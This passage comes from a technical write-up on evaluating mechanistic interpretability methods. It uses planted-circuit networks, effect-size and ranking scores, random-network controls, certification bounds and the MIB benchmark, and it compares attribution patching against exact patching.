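| Component | Noising, γ = 0 | Noising, γ = 2 | Denoising, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head carrying A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Head carrying B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| MLP computing γAB | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head carrying N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
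| Each of the other 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 2, corrupting A lowers Y by 4 when B is 1 and by 2 when B is 0, so the effect varies across prompts. The noising effects add up to 5.5, but switching the whole prompt lowers Y by only 3.5, because the noising effects count the product three times, once each for A, B and the MLP. A method that divides the total among the components would therefore get the noising effects wrong, even if its shares were sensible for another purpose.

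Before running any method, the experimenter checks that the network answers new prompts correctly and that it responds as the program predicts when a patch replaces groups of components that were never swapped together in training. The experimenter also checks that the network's exact noising and denoising effects are within 0.05 of the table, since 0.05 is the smallest change that Gupta and colleagues count as an effect on numerical tasks. Networks that fail are discarded. For the rest, the experimenter scores methods against the program for each component's role and against exact patches for effect sizes, because a trained network never matches its program perfectly.

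### The grid

| Setting | Levels | New networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | γ = 0 or γ = 2 | Yes |
| Confounding | N equals A on 50% or 90% of prompts | No |
| Distance | A patch moves the activation to its corrupted value, or twice as far | No |
| Training seed | 10 for each value of γ | Yes |

N is random during training, so using it would not improve the network's predictions. The confounding setting changes only the prompts the method receives. When N agrees with A on 90% of these prompts, the correlation between them is 0.8. A method that ranks components by how well they predict the output will then rank the head carrying N highly, even though that head's true effect is still zero.

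At the longer distance, the method should estimate the effect of the longer move, which exact patching can still measure. After training, the experimenter adds a unit that, like the pathways Liu and Chen planted, is inactive while the head carrying A is in its normal range and changes Y when the head goes beyond it. Attribution patching cannot detect this unit because its gradient is zero on every clean prompt. If the method's error jumps at the longer distance, the experimenter can switch the unit off to measure how much of the jump the unit caused.

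The three difficulty settings have eight combinations, but only the interaction needs separate training, so ten seeds for each value of γ make 20 networks. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight GPU-hours per network, which suggests a total of 20 to 160 GPU-hours. Failures will add to this total. Only 8 of the 30 programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* produced a usable network, and at that rate 20 usable networks would take about 75 attempts. Trying each program with one seed first would be sensible, because success may depend more on the program than on the seed.

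Using more prompts makes a result more precise for one network but does not show how much the method's error varies between networks. With ten networks, a 95% confidence interval for the average error extends either side of the sample mean by about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the error across networks.

Each network gets 500 prompt pairs at each level of confounding. Each pair requires 62 runs: one clean, one corrupted, 20 noising runs at each of the two distances, and 20 denoising runs. That makes 62,000 runs per network and 1.24 million for the whole grid. Because the networks are tiny, training them is likely to take more compute than these runs.

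### The scores

Bias, root mean squared error and interval coverage measure how well a method estimates effect sizes, as they did for simulated patients. Rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the estimated order of the components matches the true order. AUROC here is the chance that a component with an effect scores higher than one without. The false-positive rate is the share of zero-effect components that the method labels as important.

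Suppose two methods, P and Q, estimate the effects of five components in a network with γ = 2.

| Component | True effect | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head carrying A | 3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Head carrying B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MLP computing γAB | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Head carrying N | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| An unused head | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

If both methods report intervals of ±0.1 and call a component important when its estimate exceeds 0.05, they score as follows.

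| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.26 | 0 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Interval coverage | 0% | 60% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 0% |

P ranks the components perfectly but gets every effect wrong. A leaderboard based on rank correlation would rank P above Q, although Q predicts the effects of patches much more accurately. P's bias of −0.26 also hides errors that range from −1.4 to +0.4, so the experimenter should report bias for each component, averaged over networks and samples of prompts. P may still be useful because its estimates are a linear function of the true effects, so a few exact patches would be enough to correct them.

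Errors in size, like P's, occur in practice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared edge attribution patching (EAP) with exact patches in GPT-2 small and found that EAP's scores were generally smaller than the true effects. A test's score can also miss errors in components it leaves out. Zhang and Wang averaged errors over only the five heads with the largest effects, so their average doesn't measure false positives among the other heads.

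Rank correlation works badly when many effects are zero. In the full network with γ = 2, 17 of the 20 components tie at zero. A method that ranked the other three correctly but gave the 17 slightly different scores would have a rank correlation of only 0.62. The experimenter should therefore compute rank correlation only for the components with nonzero effects, and use AUROC and the false-positive rate for the rest. With only three such components, rank correlation is a crude measure, and a serious comparison of rankings would need a longer program.

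The false-positive rate needs a correction for the number of components. If each of the 17 has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 58% chance of at least one.

To estimate coverage, the experimenter can repeatedly draw 50 of the 500 prompt pairs at random, compute the method's intervals from each draw, and count how often they contain the average over all 500. Methods that score each pair separately need no new runs for this.

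A difference in AUROC is also weak evidence if it comes from too few networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes a neural network trained on known circuits to recognise the connections in new ones. Its median AUROC on 16 new cases was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that could not pass information between connections. The middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980, so a gap of 0.02 is persuasive only if the improvement is consistent across cases.

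### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. If B random networks supply the comparison, the p-value is

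p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and is preserved when they pass through random layers.

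When a network is drawn from the random family, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A significant result rules out only that family as an explanation and doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is right.

The planted zero-effect components are the control for false effects. Random networks are the wrong control for effect sizes, because patching a component in one changes the output, so a method that reports an effect there may be correct. They are the control for claims about roles, such as the claim that a certain head carries A. The proposed test uses 100 untrained copies, which require no training but add 1.1 million runs, at 500 pairs per copy and 22 runs per pair.

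### Variance and certificates

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much effects vary across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. They call this variation instability, but the exact effects may vary simply because the same mechanism has different effects on different prompts. In the planted program with γ = 2, for example, corrupting B lowers Y by 0 or 3, so the standard deviation equals the mean even though the mechanism never changes.

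Méloux and colleagues then reran EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on 100 resampled data sets for each of three models and three tasks. On average, two circuits from the same model and task shared 56% of their combined connections. The overlap was 80% when they paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling them. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original prompts each time, which may explain part of the difference. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 resamples.

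Such an analysis describes a method's variability but does not establish its accuracy, since Method P could return the same wrong numbers every time. Low overlap may only mean that a network has interchangeable routes, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a guarantee about averages. The experimenter states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and defines a score between 0 and 1. If the number of samples n is fixed in advance, a 95% interval of ±ε requires

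n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²),

which is 738 samples for ±0.05. Researchers often watch the results arrive and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary interval. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every sample. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so it is safe to stop at any time.

The choice of sequence greatly affects how many samples the test needs. A simple sequence needed 1,875 samples to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, while one that adapts to the observed variance needed 102.

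The certificate covers only the stated score and interventions. In one experiment, a compressed digit classifier agreed with the original on 98% of tests when each test swapped about a tenth of the retained hidden units, but on only 56% when each test swapped half. Asiaee also clips recoveries to between 0 and 1, which changes the quantity being estimated. For example, recoveries of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but after clipping they average 0.75. The method does not address whether the score measures the right thing. If it were applied to P's scores for the head carrying A, it would produce an ever narrower interval around 1.6, not 3.

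Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a circuit would survive small changes to the data. They run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability p. A component is in the certified circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ of subsets, after allowing for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, its place then survives any r additions, deletions or replacements, where

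r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

At their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Protecting against five changes at the same τ would mean deleting about 89% of the examples each time, which may leave too few for the discovery method to work. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits needed 58% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits to reach the same accuracy.

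Anani and colleagues' theorem proves only that the selection of components is stable. It does not establish their conclusion that the circuits "provably reflect the concept", because a discovery method that returned the same three heads for any data would also be certified. An experimenter could use the planted networks to check how many of the certified components are real.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

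Mueller and colleagues mostly do without a planted answer in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its circuit track, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task use ordinary language models, the largest with eight billion parameters. The tasks include arithmetic and school science questions. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections and calculates

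faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit),

where each term is a difference in logits between two answers. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and rewards circuits that perform well. Another, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, and rewards circuits that behave like the full network. The two can conflict because a circuit without harmful components can outperform the network. Exact patching of connections reached a CPR of 2.30 on IOI in GPT-2 small.

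This approach tests methods on the models that researchers want to understand, with whatever backup components and overlapping features those models have, but a low score can be hard to interpret. MIB's second track tests whether methods can locate variables, including the carried 1 in addition. The best result in Llama-3.1-8B was 65% agreement with the expected answers after a swap, and results in Gemma-2-2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that the methods cannot find. In a network with a planted carry, only the second explanation would be possible.

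Confounding can also enter through the prompts, as it did with the carry. The methods seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers when the prompts in each pair differed only in the carry, but not when the pairs were random. In the pairs that differed only in the carry, the tens digit of the answer always changed with it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that non-linear methods later did much better on this track. Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough mapping can match any algorithm to a network, so it is unclear whether this improvement is real progress. Testing the methods on a network in which the experimenter knows where each variable is would help settle the question.

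On MIB's one planted circuit, a simplified version of IOI, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81, but exact patching of connections scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. This is puzzling because exact patching had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. Chance may also have contributed. AUROC seems noisy on this network, since random scores averaged 0.44 over three draws when they should average 0.5. A single planted network isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

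The scores conflict for other methods too. Attribution patching with average activations as replacements came second on the planted circuit (0.78), but on GPT-2 small its CMD was 0.29, compared with 0.03 when the replacements came from other prompts. These results differ in both network and score, so they do not show which caused the conflict. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks for each circuit because the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods. Researchers can use CMD on any model. Calculating it on the 20 planted networks, alongside AUROC and the errors in effect size, would show how well it tracks the known answer.
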